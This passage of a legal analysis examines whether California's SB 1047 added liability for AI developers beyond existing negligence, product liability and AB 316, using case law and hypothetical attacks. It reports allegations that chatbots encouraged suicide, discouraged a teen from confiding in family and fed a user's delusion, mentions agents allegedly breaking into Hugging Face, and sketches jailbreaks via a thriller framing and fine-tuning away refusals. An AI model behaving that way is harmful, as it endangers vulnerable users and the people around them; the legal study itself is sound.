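Responsibility did not pass entirely to the new developer, because the first developer's protocol had to account for the risk that others would build dangerous new models from its own. If the first developer had released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without considering that risk, the state could still have argued that the release materially enabled any resulting harm.

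The Chamber was more accurate about small modifications, because the original developer stayed responsible for them and the bill placed no duties on the fine-tuner. But the developer only had to take reasonable care, although the engine comparison implied automatic liability. The fine-tuner could still go to prison or be sued under other laws.

### How California courts have treated misuse

The duty of care in negligence law has long included not exposing others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's reasonably foreseeable conduct, a rule the California Court of Appeal restated in *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018). A defendant can avoid liability if the third person's act was a "superseding cause", which breaks the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Misuse of a product qualifies only if it is "so highly extraordinary as to be unforeseeable". A developer could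 hardly say this about jailbreaks, which users were posting online within days of most major releases.

Four California cases show how far the rule goes.

The first, the California Supreme Court's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), was about a rock station with a large teenage audience. The station offered a prize to the first listener who could find a disc jockey as he drove from place to place. Two teenagers chased him in separate cars, and one of them forced an uninvolved driver off the road and killed him. RKO, which owned the station, argued that it owed the dead man no duty of care. The court unanimously upheld the damages award against RKO (Schreiber 2018).

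The teenagers drove recklessly, but the station had given them a reason to race. *Weirum* would help someone suing a developer whose model had encouraged an attacker or coached him through each stage, but it would help much less if the model had answered one innocent-looking question.

In July 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building, mostly with assault pistols made by Navegar. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the company, arguing that it should never have sold such a weapon to the public. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim five to one in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001).

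The ruling gives AI developers little reason to expect the same protection, because the majority relied on a 1983 statute that barred courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its dangers outweighed its benefits. The majority did not decide whether Navegar would have owed the victims a duty without that statute. Justice Werdegar, who dissented, thought it would, since a gun maker has the same general duty as any other manufacturer towards people its business foreseeably affects. The trial judge had taken the opposite view, noting that courts across the country had refused to hold gun makers liable merely because buyers might misuse a gun.

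*Merrill* therefore supports neither side on ordinary negligence. A special law protected the gun industry, and California's legislators responded to the decision by repealing that law the following year. California has never had a similar law for AI developers.

*Modisette* is the case that best supports the developers. On Christmas Eve 2014, a driver in Texas who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling application, hit a stationary car at highway speed and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family sued Apple, which had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to stop people from using such functions while driving but had not put it in the phone.

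The Court of Appeal held that Apple owed the family no duty of care. It agreed that such accidents were foreseeable, that on the facts alleged the crash would not have happened if the phone had had the lock, and that another person's involvement did not by itself rule out a duty. But it found the connection between the phone's design and the crash too loose, because nothing Apple did "induced Wilhelm's reckless driving". It also found that a duty to disable phones in moving cars would have placed too great a burden on manufacturers and the public, when California law allowed drivers some use of their phones.

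The California Supreme Court decided the fourth case, *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp.*, in 2017. A pregnant woman took a generic copy of Brethine, a drug Novartis had once made, and her twins later claimed it had injured their brains. Novartis had not made the pills and had sold its rights to the drug six years earlier. The twins argued that Novartis had known of the danger and left it off the label, which generic manufacturers had to copy word for word.

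All the justices of the California Supreme Court agreed that the maker of a brand-name drug has a duty to warn people who take the generic version, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*. They split 4–3 on whether a company keeps that duty after selling its rights to the drug. The majority held that it does if the label was already faulty at the time of the sale and the injury was a foreseeable result. The dissenters warned of "liability in perpetuity", Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports.

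*T.H.* points against developers, because the company was answerable for another company's product, years after giving up control. In a comment that Chamber of Progress quotes, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation raised a similar worry about SB 1047, that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining of their models. But the generic manufacturers in *T.H.* had no choice about the label, whereas someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards changes what the developer got right. The case therefore fits better where a flaw passes unaltered from the original model into the copies.

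Whether a court followed *Weirum* or *Modisette* would depend largely on what the model had contributed. The phone in *Modisette* gave its owner a chance to be careless, as a radio or a hot cup of coffee might. A model that works out why a batch of nerve agent failed is much more closely connected to the harm, because it gives the attacker a skill he lacks. The second reason in *Modisette* is more useful to developers. Millions of people use AI models for lawful work, and a judge might hesitate to impose a duty that made the models much worse for all of them.

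*Modisette* also shows a problem with the bill's phrase "materially enabled." The court thought the phone was a necessary part of the chain of events but too remote to be a legal cause. Yet the phone could naturally be said to have "materially enabled" the crash. If judges had read the phrase that way, developers would have had to guard against some harms that are too remote for liability under negligence law. Calvin's explanation suggests that the sponsors did not want this, but judges might have given little weight to a sponsor's memo.

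### Three attacks

**A jailbroken model on the company's own servers.** A man tells a model that he is writing a thriller. Over two days he gets it to find a flaw in the software that controls a city's water supply and explain exactly how to exploit it. He exploits the flaw, and 300 people die.

He could not have found the flaw himself, so the model materially enabled the attack. The remaining question is whether the company took reasonable care. If the thriller trick had been on public forums for three months and the company had done nothing about it, the state would have had a strong case. If the trick was new and got past good monitoring, the company might well have won, at least under the clauses that refer to care.

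The result in an ordinary negligence suit would probably be similar. The company would cite *Modisette*, but Apple was not a party to the driver's call. This company's own computers produced the instructions, and it could have cut off the man's access at any time during the two days.

A company might publish the weights of a covered model, and a small group might then spend $200 on further training to remove the model's refusals and use it to make a virus more contagious. The training would cost far less than $200 by the figures Brookings gives for the open models of 2024.

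The group had no duties as a developer under the bill because it was far below the threshold. The original company might have relied on the drafting error that seems to exclude cheaply fine-tuned copies from the definition of a derivative.

The state could have answered that the original model enabled the attack, since without it the group would have had nothing to modify. The company's protocol also had to cover later modifications, including fine-tuning of any size.

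Calvin's test leads to the same conclusion. People with $200 cannot build from scratch a model that cost over $100 million to train. It would be a weak excuse for the company to say that they could have downloaded a rival's model instead, just as a shop that sells a gun to an obviously drunk man cannot defend itself by saying that he could have bought one across the road.

The company's real defence would be that it released the model carefully. It would need to have tested copies with the safeguards removed, because somebody was sure to make them. If those copies could do nothing dangerous in serious tests, the release may have been reasonable even though it led to harm. If the tests showed that such a copy could help design a virus, it is hard to see what defence the company would have. The Chamber complained that it was unclear when releasing a model could ever be reasonable if a developer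 could not eliminate the possibility of misuse. Reasonable care does not require eliminating that possibility, but in practice it might never have been reasonable to release an open model with a known and deadly ability.

The Chamber's example of added weapons data is harder. Suppose the group spends $9 million training the model on thousands of confidential laboratory records. Most of what makes the resulting model deadly comes from those records, though the original model supplies general scientific ability. The exclusion for "other software" does not clearly apply, because the records are data. A court would have had to decide how much of the danger existed before the group trained the model, and experts could easily disagree.

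An experienced hacker spends three months preparing an attack on a power grid. He asks a model to tidy up some of his code, which saves him an hour, and the attack succeeds.

The model did help, so under the June wording the state could have said that it "enabled" the attack. But it did not "materially" enable the attack, because the attacker would have done the same damage an hour later without the model. The same reasoning applies to Ball's phishing email if the hacker could easily have got a decent one elsewhere. The June amendments had removed the clearest answer to Ball's example, but the word "materially" provided another.

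The amount of time saved is not decisive. If the hacker got in ten minutes before the grid's operator was due to install a security update, the attack would have failed without the hour the model saved. The developer would then have argued that it could not have foreseen this, and that tidying up ordinary code does not create an unreasonable risk. Those arguments would be much weaker if the model had done three months of expert work in an hour.

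### What a licence can waive

Ball also argued in Hyperdimensional that broad liability waivers had been "a key part of open-source software's success", for both independent programmers and giant companies. He called SB 1047 a light attack on the foundations of the digital economy.

Open-source licences usually state that the software comes "as is", without warranty, and that its authors are not liable for damage. Someone who gives away a scheduling program needs this protection, because a dental practice that paid nothing for it might otherwise sue over a week's lost income when the program failed. The practice accepted the licence when it took the software, so a court will usually hold it to those terms.

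If a hospital uses free software to control an infusion pump and a fault kills a patient, the licence does not prevent her family from suing the author, because she never accepted it. They might lose for other reasons, such as the hospital's own failure to test the pump. Product liability can cover people who have not agreed to a licence. In *Merrill*, the court quoted a standard textbook's description of it as covering "purchasers, users, and bystanders".

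Like the patient, most victims of a critical harm, such as a nerve gas attack at a railway station, would not have agreed to the model's licence. The Attorney General would not have agreed to it either, so a licence could not have blocked a claim for a civil penalty. The licences had never protected developers against claims by strangers, so SB 1047 did not remove such a protection.

Strangers have still rarely sued open-source developers, more because of negligence law than because of licences. Most software failures cost money without injuring anyone, and negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses. The link between a free program and an injury is often remote, and many developers have too little money to be worth suing. If Ball's point was that software has flourished partly because its developers rarely face lawsuits, the objection about waivers does not refute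 it. But that freedom from lawsuits developed around ordinary software, and a model that helps someone kill hundreds of people is a very different case.

Licences can also move losses between businesses. A developer might let a company use its model only if the company promises to pay any claims that result. The victims could still sue the developer, which would then try to recover the money from the company. SB 1047 would have voided such terms where the liability arose under the bill. Ball had firmer grounds here for saying that the bill interfered with how software companies manage risk.

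## What California law already asked of AI developers

The claim that SB 1047 mostly restated existing law depends on what that law required. In 2024 California's general duty of care applied to AI developers because nothing exempted them. But no appellate court in the state had applied it to the developer of an AI model, and the victim of a catastrophe would have struggled to prove several parts of a claim. Many people who lost only money would have had no negligence claim.

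### The general duty and its exceptions

When carelessness causes physical injury or property damage, California courts presume under section 1714 that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, then ask whether anything justifies an exception. Justice Cuéllar (2019) explained this approach for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. A person hurt by an AI model therefore did not need an earlier case about AI to establish that the developer owed them a duty, because the developer had to persuade a judge to exempt it.

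The test for exceptions comes from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about a bathroom tap. Nancy Christian knew that its handle was cracked, but she didn't warn her guest, James Rowland, and it broke in his hand and cut through tendons and nerves. Under older rules, a host owed a guest very little. The California Supreme Court dropped those rules in favour of section 1714 and listed the main reasons a court might have for limiting the duty:

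1. how foreseeable the harm was;
2. how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury;
3. how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury;
4. how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
5. whether liability would help prevent future harm;
6. what burden a duty would place on defendants and on the community;
7. whether insurance is available, and at what cost.

Judges apply these factors to whole categories of conduct and leave it to the jury to decide whether one company was careless. A court would therefore have asked whether developers in general should be exempt from any duty to the people their models might hurt, not whether a particular developer should have run one more test.

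A blanket exemption from the duty of care seems unlikely. Several developers had warned in public that future models might help people make weapons, so they would have had difficulty arguing that such harm was unforeseeable. The factors most in their favor were the burden of a duty and the lack of insurance for catastrophes. They had a better chance of winning a narrower exception, perhaps for crimes to which a general-purpose model had contributed little. Apple had won on similar grounds in *Modisette*.

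Writers on both sides of the argument over SB 1047 agreed that tort law already applied to AI developers. According to one Lawfare article, frontier developers "already have considerable liability exposure under existing tort law". In another, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) called the bill a step towards the negligence approach he favoured, but added that courts need not wait for legislation. After the veto, even Dean Ball wrote in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability "always exists in the background" unless a law removes it, and that no law did so for software.

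RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers large-scale harm that AI models inflict themselves and harm that people use them to inflict. It also starts from the general duty of care, but warns that courts in different states may decide new questions differently and that juries are hard to predict. A developer could therefore know that it owed a duty but not how much that duty would cost.

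One possible defence was Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Choi reported substantial doubts that it covers AI models, because a model generates its own answers. No California appellate court had decided that question either.

### Proving carelessness

Suppose a model helps a saboteur release chlorine gas from a water treatment plant, and a woman who lives nearby suffers permanent lung damage. If she sues the developer, she has to convince a jury that the developer was more likely than not careless, which means showing what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

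Choi thought this could be difficult. People have tried for decades to define "reasonable" software development and remain sharply divided. The National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" in its AI risk management framework. But commercial developers use similar techniques and belong to a fairly small community, so Choi had some hope that they would agree on standards.

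He also expected that a reasonable developer would have to know the techniques in common use but would not have to adopt research that was not yet well established. That standard is fair to developers, but it is a problem for the woman with lung damage if the only test that would have exposed the danger appeared in a paper three months before the model's release.

Choi suggested that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors. A developer that followed a recognised minority approach would then meet the standard, even if most experts disagreed with it. Courts could still condemn practices that nobody defends, and experts would have to explain in public what the industry does. The drawback is that if every company tests too little, each can cite that custom as a defence.

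Outsiders also know little about what developers do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes their practices as "often highly opaque". A plaintiff can demand internal documents once her lawsuit is under way, but she needs enough facts at the start to persuade a judge not to dismiss it.

A Georgia court's 2025 ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a claim can fail for lack of evidence about standards. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and the judge ruled for OpenAI before trial. One of her several reasons was that he had not shown what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Showing that OpenAI had released a system it knew could make mistakes was not enough. The case concerned harm to reputation under Georgia law, but a plaintiff in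 California would also have to compare the developer's conduct with that of a careful company.

### Proving the cause

The woman must also show that more care would have saved her. Choi pointed out that this is easy to show in some cases, such as when a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier. It is harder when the developer argues that the missing precaution would not have worked.

If the company carelessly skipped a test that had a 40 percent chance of revealing the model's knowledge of chlorine plants, the plaintiff would lose on that evidence, because more likely than not the test would have missed the danger and the attack would have happened anyway. She probably could not claim 40 percent of her losses either, since a California appeals court refused in 1991 to compensate a patient for a lost chance of a better result. If the chance had been 60 percent, she could recover all her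 losses. Nobody has reliable figures for how often tests of AI models catch a real danger, so the experts on each side could argue for almost any number.

It may not even be clear which model helped. The saboteur might have consulted three, including an open model on his own laptop that kept no record. California has an unusual rule for a similar problem, which comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not. The woman could use this rule only if she first proved that every developer whose model might have helped had been careless.

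### Losses that are only financial

In October 2015 a well at a gas storage site near Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles, began to leak. The leak took four months to stop, and about 15,000 people moved out. Local businesses sued the Southern California Gas Company for the income they lost when their customers left. None of the businesses claimed injury or property damage.

The California Supreme Court ruled against the businesses even though it accepted that such losses were real and foreseeable. Cuéllar saw no sensible way to limit who could recover. The businesses had proposed a limit of five miles from the leak, and he asked why a shop 4.9 miles away should recover its profits when one 5.1 miles away could not. A supplier ten miles away might have lost just as much. He also worried that if the limit followed the evacuation zone, a company would have a reason to argue for a smaller evacuation.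 He called the rule against recovery "the least-worst rule out there".

The main exception is for people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. A notary who botches a will may have to compensate the person who should have inherited. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no such connection with the developer.

Suppose that hackers use a model to scramble the scheduling software at a large port for two weeks. No property is damaged and nobody is hurt, but shipping companies, lorry drivers, warehouses and shops lose $500 million between them. Under the gas leak decision, any of these businesses without a special relationship to the developer probably couldn't recover their losses from it in negligence, even if they proved it had been grossly careless.

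Physical damage changes the result, but only for some of the money. Here is another attack on the port with the same total loss.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable if the victim proves negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes that collide | $40 million | Yes |
| Food that rots when refrigerated containers lose power | $35 million | Yes |
| Income the cranes' owner loses during repairs | $25 million | Yes, because it results from damage to the owner's property |
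| Sales and wages lost by everyone else | $400 million | No |

In a $500 million disaster, the victims could recover $100 million, and the other $400 million in losses would fall on people with no claim in negligence. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits would therefore underinvest in precautions, because it would count only the $100 million.

The rule might be less strict for cyberattacks. In a footnote, Cuéllar expressed no view on whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace, and cited a Pennsylvania case in which employees sued a medical centre after hackers stole their personal data. Choi described data breaches as a notable exception to the rule. But the Pennsylvania employees were a definite group who had given their employer the data, while the businesses around a port look more like the shops in Porter Ranch.

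Victims might also argue that the hackers damaged their data, and that data is property. A California appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2003, when a company that had lost its database asked its insurer to pay for "direct physical loss". That decision depended on the wording of an insurance policy, so a court could decide differently in a negligence suit.

Legislators can change the rule for particular industries, as the court noted in the gas leak decision. After an oil spill, for example, a Californian who earns at least a quarter of their income from activities that use the affected natural resources can claim lost profits without proving fault. California had no such statute for AI.

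### A company that cannot pay

Even a victim who proves their whole case may not be paid in full, because the company may run out of money. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and insurance, and its model causes $20 billion in deaths, injuries and property damage. If the victims share the $2 billion in proportion to their losses, each gets ten cents on the dollar.

The limit also weakens the company's reason to take care. Say that a monitoring system costs $15 million a year and removes a 0.1 percent annual chance of that disaster. It is worth buying, because it prevents

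0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

in expected harm each year. But the company cannot lose more than the $2 billion it has, so the system saves the company only

0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million

a year. A director who cared only about the company's liability would refuse to buy it.

The problem is smaller for a developer owned by one of the world's richest companies, though a bad enough catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. The law did not require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and insurers have trouble pricing rare losses of uncertain size anyway.

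### Whether a model is a product

Under product liability law, the woman with lung damage would not have to prove that the developer was careless. In California, a manufacturer is usually strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product's design or manufacture. One test for a design defect compares the danger with the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Under this test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

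She would first have to persuade the court that the model was a product. In 1985 a California appeals court treated aircraft navigation charts as products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court applying California law refused to do the same for an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Two readers had relied on the book, eaten mushrooms they picked and needed liver transplants. The court thought that product liability should not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that software might be a product.

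Courts split again in 2023, in lawsuits over social media. A state judge in Los Angeles dismissed product liability claims against several platforms but let a negligence claim go ahead. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms' features one at a time and allowed some of the product claims.

Model weights that anyone can download look quite like a product, but a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers and changes every few weeks looks more like a service. Choi raised this doubt about whether AI in general is a product. Complaints about a model's features also differ from complaints about its answers. A complaint that the company built no way to detect suspicious accounts concerns design, whereas a complaint that the model gave dangerous advice about chlorine resembles the mushroom case.

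Choi did not think product liability was much stricter than negligence in practice, since courts have brought reasonableness into most of it. He also feared that product liability would encourage companies to treat a released model as finished and disclaim responsibility for what people did with it.

Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts with dynamite, for example, has to pay for the damage however careful they were. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to these activities, which he describes as uncommon and risky even when people take care. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the training could count as uncommon even though millions of people use the models. But California judges have usually reserved this rule for physical hazards such as explosives and poisonous gas, and a developer in 2024 had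 little reason to expect a court to extend it to software.

### Negligence without a defect

If a model is a product, the developer might argue that a victim must prove a defect even when suing for negligence. The California Supreme Court considered that argument in August 2026, in a case about HIV drugs.

Gilead Sciences sold TDF, an effective drug that could harm patients' kidneys and bones. In 2004 it stopped studying a related drug, TAF, which reached the market in 2015. Patients who had taken TDF sued for negligence. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect its profits from TDF, which the company denied. The patients conceded, however, that TDF was not defective.

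In January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Court of Appeal let their claim proceed, reasoning that a manufacturer's duty of care could "extend beyond the duty not to market a defective product". The ruling favored anyone hoping to sue an AI developer for negligence, though the state's Supreme Court later agreed to review it.

The Supreme Court reversed it. Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe such a duty but left the general question open. Even if the duty existed, he wrote, the *Rowland* factors justified an exception. Gilead's evidence for TAF in 2004 came from a two-week trial with 30 patients, which could not reliably show that a new drug was safer. Any link between the delay and a patient's injury also depended on later trials, the federal regulator and doctors' choices.

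Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have gone further. In her view, California law had long required proof of a defect in any negligence claim against a manufacturer over injuries from its product. Justice Evans dissented.

The exception would help an AI company accused of failing to finish a safer model while it sold an acceptable one. It would not cover a company accused of leaving an available safeguard out of the model it sold, because Groban wrote that the decision did not affect claims of negligent design.

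The doubts he expressed matter more for AI. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the RAND primer, has defended negligence as the best way for tort law to deal with frontier models. According to the summary in The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover a company's internal use of a model, poor protection of its weights, open releases, and supplying a sound model to someone who should not have it. A company could be careless in several of those ways even if its model had no defect. If a court adopted Guerrero's position and also treated models as products, some of those claims might fail.

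Not all of these claims would fail. A thief who copies a model's weights has not bought a product, and a victim who sues over the poor security is objecting to how the company managed its property, which section 1714 covers. A company that keeps serving a customer after its own staff have flagged him as dangerous has also been careless in a way that is separate from the model's design. But since August 2026 a developer has had a better argument that it owes no duty beyond selling a sound product, so a plaintiff may sometimes do better to call the model a service.

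The decision also raises a problem for AI safety research. Groban feared that manufacturers would avoid studying alternatives if early findings could later become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that the threat of liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious weakness in relying on lawsuits alone, because society depends heavily on those developers to find the risks.

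### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Assembly Bill 316 has since added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. From 1 January 2026, the section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly passed the bill's final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). As Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows, the section defines AI broadly, with no threshold for computing power or cost, so it covers a small company's chatbot as well as a frontier model.

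The section does not make anyone strictly liable. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets a defendant offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts called the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, that it had taken reasonable care to isolate the agents, or that Hugging Face had lost only money.

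AB 316 probably changed little for developers who were clearly careless. In 2024, Choi had found the argument that an AI breaks the chain of causation "much less persuasive" than other defences. He reasoned that a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is responsible for the general kind of harm that follows, even if it could not predict the details. AB 316 spares plaintiffs from having to rebut that defence in court. It also suggests that legislators in 2025 expected ordinary lawsuits against AI developers and wanted them to be able to succeed.

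### The chatbot lawsuits

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the sponsor of AB 316, had in mind cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", as her office's press release *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) put it. These cases have given courts their first real chance to apply tort law to chatbot makers.

The best-known ruling came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters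 expressed. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

The ruling is good evidence that ordinary tort law can apply to a developer, but Conway applied Florida law and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the boy's death.

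In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in a California court in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim negligence and strict product liability, among other things, so they do not have to choose between the two theories at the start. OpenAI replied that November, denying responsibility and arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. AB 316 does not prevent that defence, because OpenAI is blaming Adam's conduct and not the AI's.

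Another San Francisco case is closer to the disasters SB 1047 was about, because the victim was not the user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. She had never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, and the companies can argue that her son was responsible for her death. A ruling on whether they owed her a duty of care would therefore clarify the law behind SB 1047 more than *Garcia* does.

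These lawsuits support the view that developers never had general immunity, but they do not raise several of the hardest problems. The families have records of long conversations, so they know which model was involved and what it wrote. They are suing over deaths, so the bar on recovering purely financial losses does not affect them, and the defendants can afford to pay damages for a single death. A victim of the chlorine attack might have no conversation to show the court, and the port's customers would have no physical injury.

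## Whether the bill created new liability

SB 1047 would have created some new liability, though less than its critics claimed and in different areas. Developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, but the bill would have let the state enforce it directly and added several duties that negligence law does not impose, such as hiring an auditor. The civil penalties got most of the attention, but after a catastrophe they would have been small compared with the compensation a careless developer could already owe.

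### Five ways to add liability

A statute can add to a company's liability by imposing new duties, letting new people sue, creating new remedies, allowing suits before anyone is hurt, or making an existing claim easier to prove. The table compares California law in 2024 with the bill's final text on each point.

| Question | California law in 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| New duties? | Reasonable care, with no general duty to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor, report near misses or keep an off switch | All four, and a ban on release at an unreasonable risk |
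| New plaintiffs? | People the model hurt; public lawyers under nuisance and unfair competition law | The Attorney General, for any breach; employees, for a court order against retaliation |
| New remedies? | Compensation; punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud | Civil penalties; damages and legal fees in the state's own suit; limits on contracts and corporate structures that avoid liability |
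| Liability without harm? | No damages in negligence; court orders in some cases | Court orders for any breach; penalties only for an imminent risk |
| Easier proof? | The victim has to find out what the company did | Published protocols and audits, test records, and perhaps a presumption of carelessness |

### Duties that negligence law does not impose

Section 1714 already required developers to be careful, but not to write anything down. The bill would have required a developer to publish a redacted version of its safety and security protocol, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and keep the protocol until five years after it stopped offering the model.

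The yearly audit went further by requiring the auditor to assess the developer's compliance in detail, list any breaches and sign the report, and the developer to publish a redacted copy. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a real cost that a developer might not otherwise bear. He cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, $500,000 is a quarter of one percent of the computing bill.

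The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents, whereas negligence law does not require a company to disclose a near miss. The 72-hour deadline would have started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened, so a company could not have gained time by investigating slowly.

The duty to be able to shut a model down comes closest to ordinary care, since a jury might well think it careless to run a dangerous system with no off switch. The requirement also caused a lot of confusion. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. Brookings found some basis for her reading in the June text, which limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but also mentioned "a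 covered model" without that limit.

The August text also limited the shutdown requirement, so a company that released a model openly would have had to be able to stop only its own copies. Mowshowitz called this a special exception for open models and worried that nobody could turn off the other copies in an emergency.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was closer to existing law, under which a careless release that hurt people could already lead to damages. But the bill would have forbidden the release before anyone was hurt and let a court stop it.

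### The state as plaintiff

In 2024, California's Attorney General could already sue a business for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that lied to customers about its safety tests could face such a suit.

Public nuisance law could apply more broadly. Ten California cities and counties used it against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, and won an order requiring the companies to pay for removing the hazard from homes. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. However, no court had applied nuisance law to the developer of an AI model, and a judge might have doubted that it covered such a case.

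SB 1047 would have replaced this uncertain route with a clear one. The Attorney General could have sued for any violation without showing that the state had suffered a loss, and could have recovered legal fees, although in most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers.

The bill also let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages" but did not specify whose losses these were. It sent penalties to a state law-enforcement fund but had no rule for distributing damages. On a narrow reading, the state could recover only its own losses, such as damage to public buildings. Even that would have created new liability if it included the cost of emergency services, because California courts have usually refused to let governments recover such costs unless a statute allows it.

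On a broad reading of the clause, the Attorney General could have sued for losses across the whole economy. Under the rule in the gas leak decision, most people who lose only money cannot recover it in negligence. That rule limits the duty of care, and legislators can override it. A claim under SB 1047 would have rested on the statute, so a court might have let the state recover lost sales that shops and trucking companies could not recover themselves. Neither side in the debate paid much attention to the clause, although it could have cost a developer far more than the penalties.

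The broad reading has two problems. Legislators who meant to overturn a well-known rule for one industry would normally have said so clearly, and the bill had no method for dividing the money or preventing a victim from collecting twice. A cautious court would probably have preferred the narrow reading, but a developer could not have counted on that.

California's Labor Code already protected workers who reported what they reasonably believed to be a breach of the law. SB 1047 would also have protected those who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary order against it. The bill defined employees to include contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers.

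### Contracts and corporate structures

The bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it, or that shifted the liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Contracts that excuse a person from responsibility for breaking the law have been unenforceable under the Civil Code since 1872, so the ban on waivers was not new. The ban on shifting liability was newer, because businesses routinely promise to cover each other's legal costs.

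The clause restricted shifting liability to others only when this was done in exchange for access to a developer's products or services. A company could still have bought insurance, since an insurer takes on risk in return for a premium. The clause also covered only liability "arising from a violation of this chapter". If a hospital had agreed to pay ordinary negligence claims resulting from its use of a model, the agreement might have been valid, although a court would have had to decide how to treat conduct that was both negligent and a violation.

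Another clause concerned companies that structure themselves to avoid paying damages. Suppose a corporation worth $300 billion sets up a subsidiary with $50 million to train its riskiest model. If the model causes a disaster, the parent can normally argue that the subsidiary is a separate company. California courts already ignore that separation when the two are really one business and an injustice would otherwise follow, but they do so sparingly.

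SB 1047 provided that a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. Each affiliate would then have been liable for the whole amount. This mandatory wording would have reduced judges' discretion. But the clause applied only to the Attorney General's action, so a private victim would still have had to rely on the older rule. It also would not have helped if the whole corporate group was bankrupt.

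### A release that causes $600 million of damage

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and releases it carelessly. A criminal uses it to attack a regional power grid, and the damage comes to $600 million. This is the developer's first violation, so the most it can owe as a penalty is

10% × $200 million = $20 million

That is about 3 percent of the damage. The two versions of the accident below assume that everyone can prove their case and that no court awards punitive damages.

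| What the $600 million consists of | Most the developer owes under negligence law | Most it owes with SB 1047 as well |
|---|---|---|
| All property damage | $600 million | $620 million |
| $150 million of property damage and $450 million of trade lost by other businesses | $150 million | $170 million, or $620 million if the state can recover the lost trade |

In the first version the bill hardly changes the total. In the second, nearly everything depends on the meaning of "monetary damages".

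The penalty could have been larger if the court counted several violations. The company might have skipped a test, installed weak safeguards and released the model in spite of an unreasonable risk. If those were three separate violations, and the higher cap applied to the later two, the maximum would be

$20 million + $60 million + $60 million = $140 million

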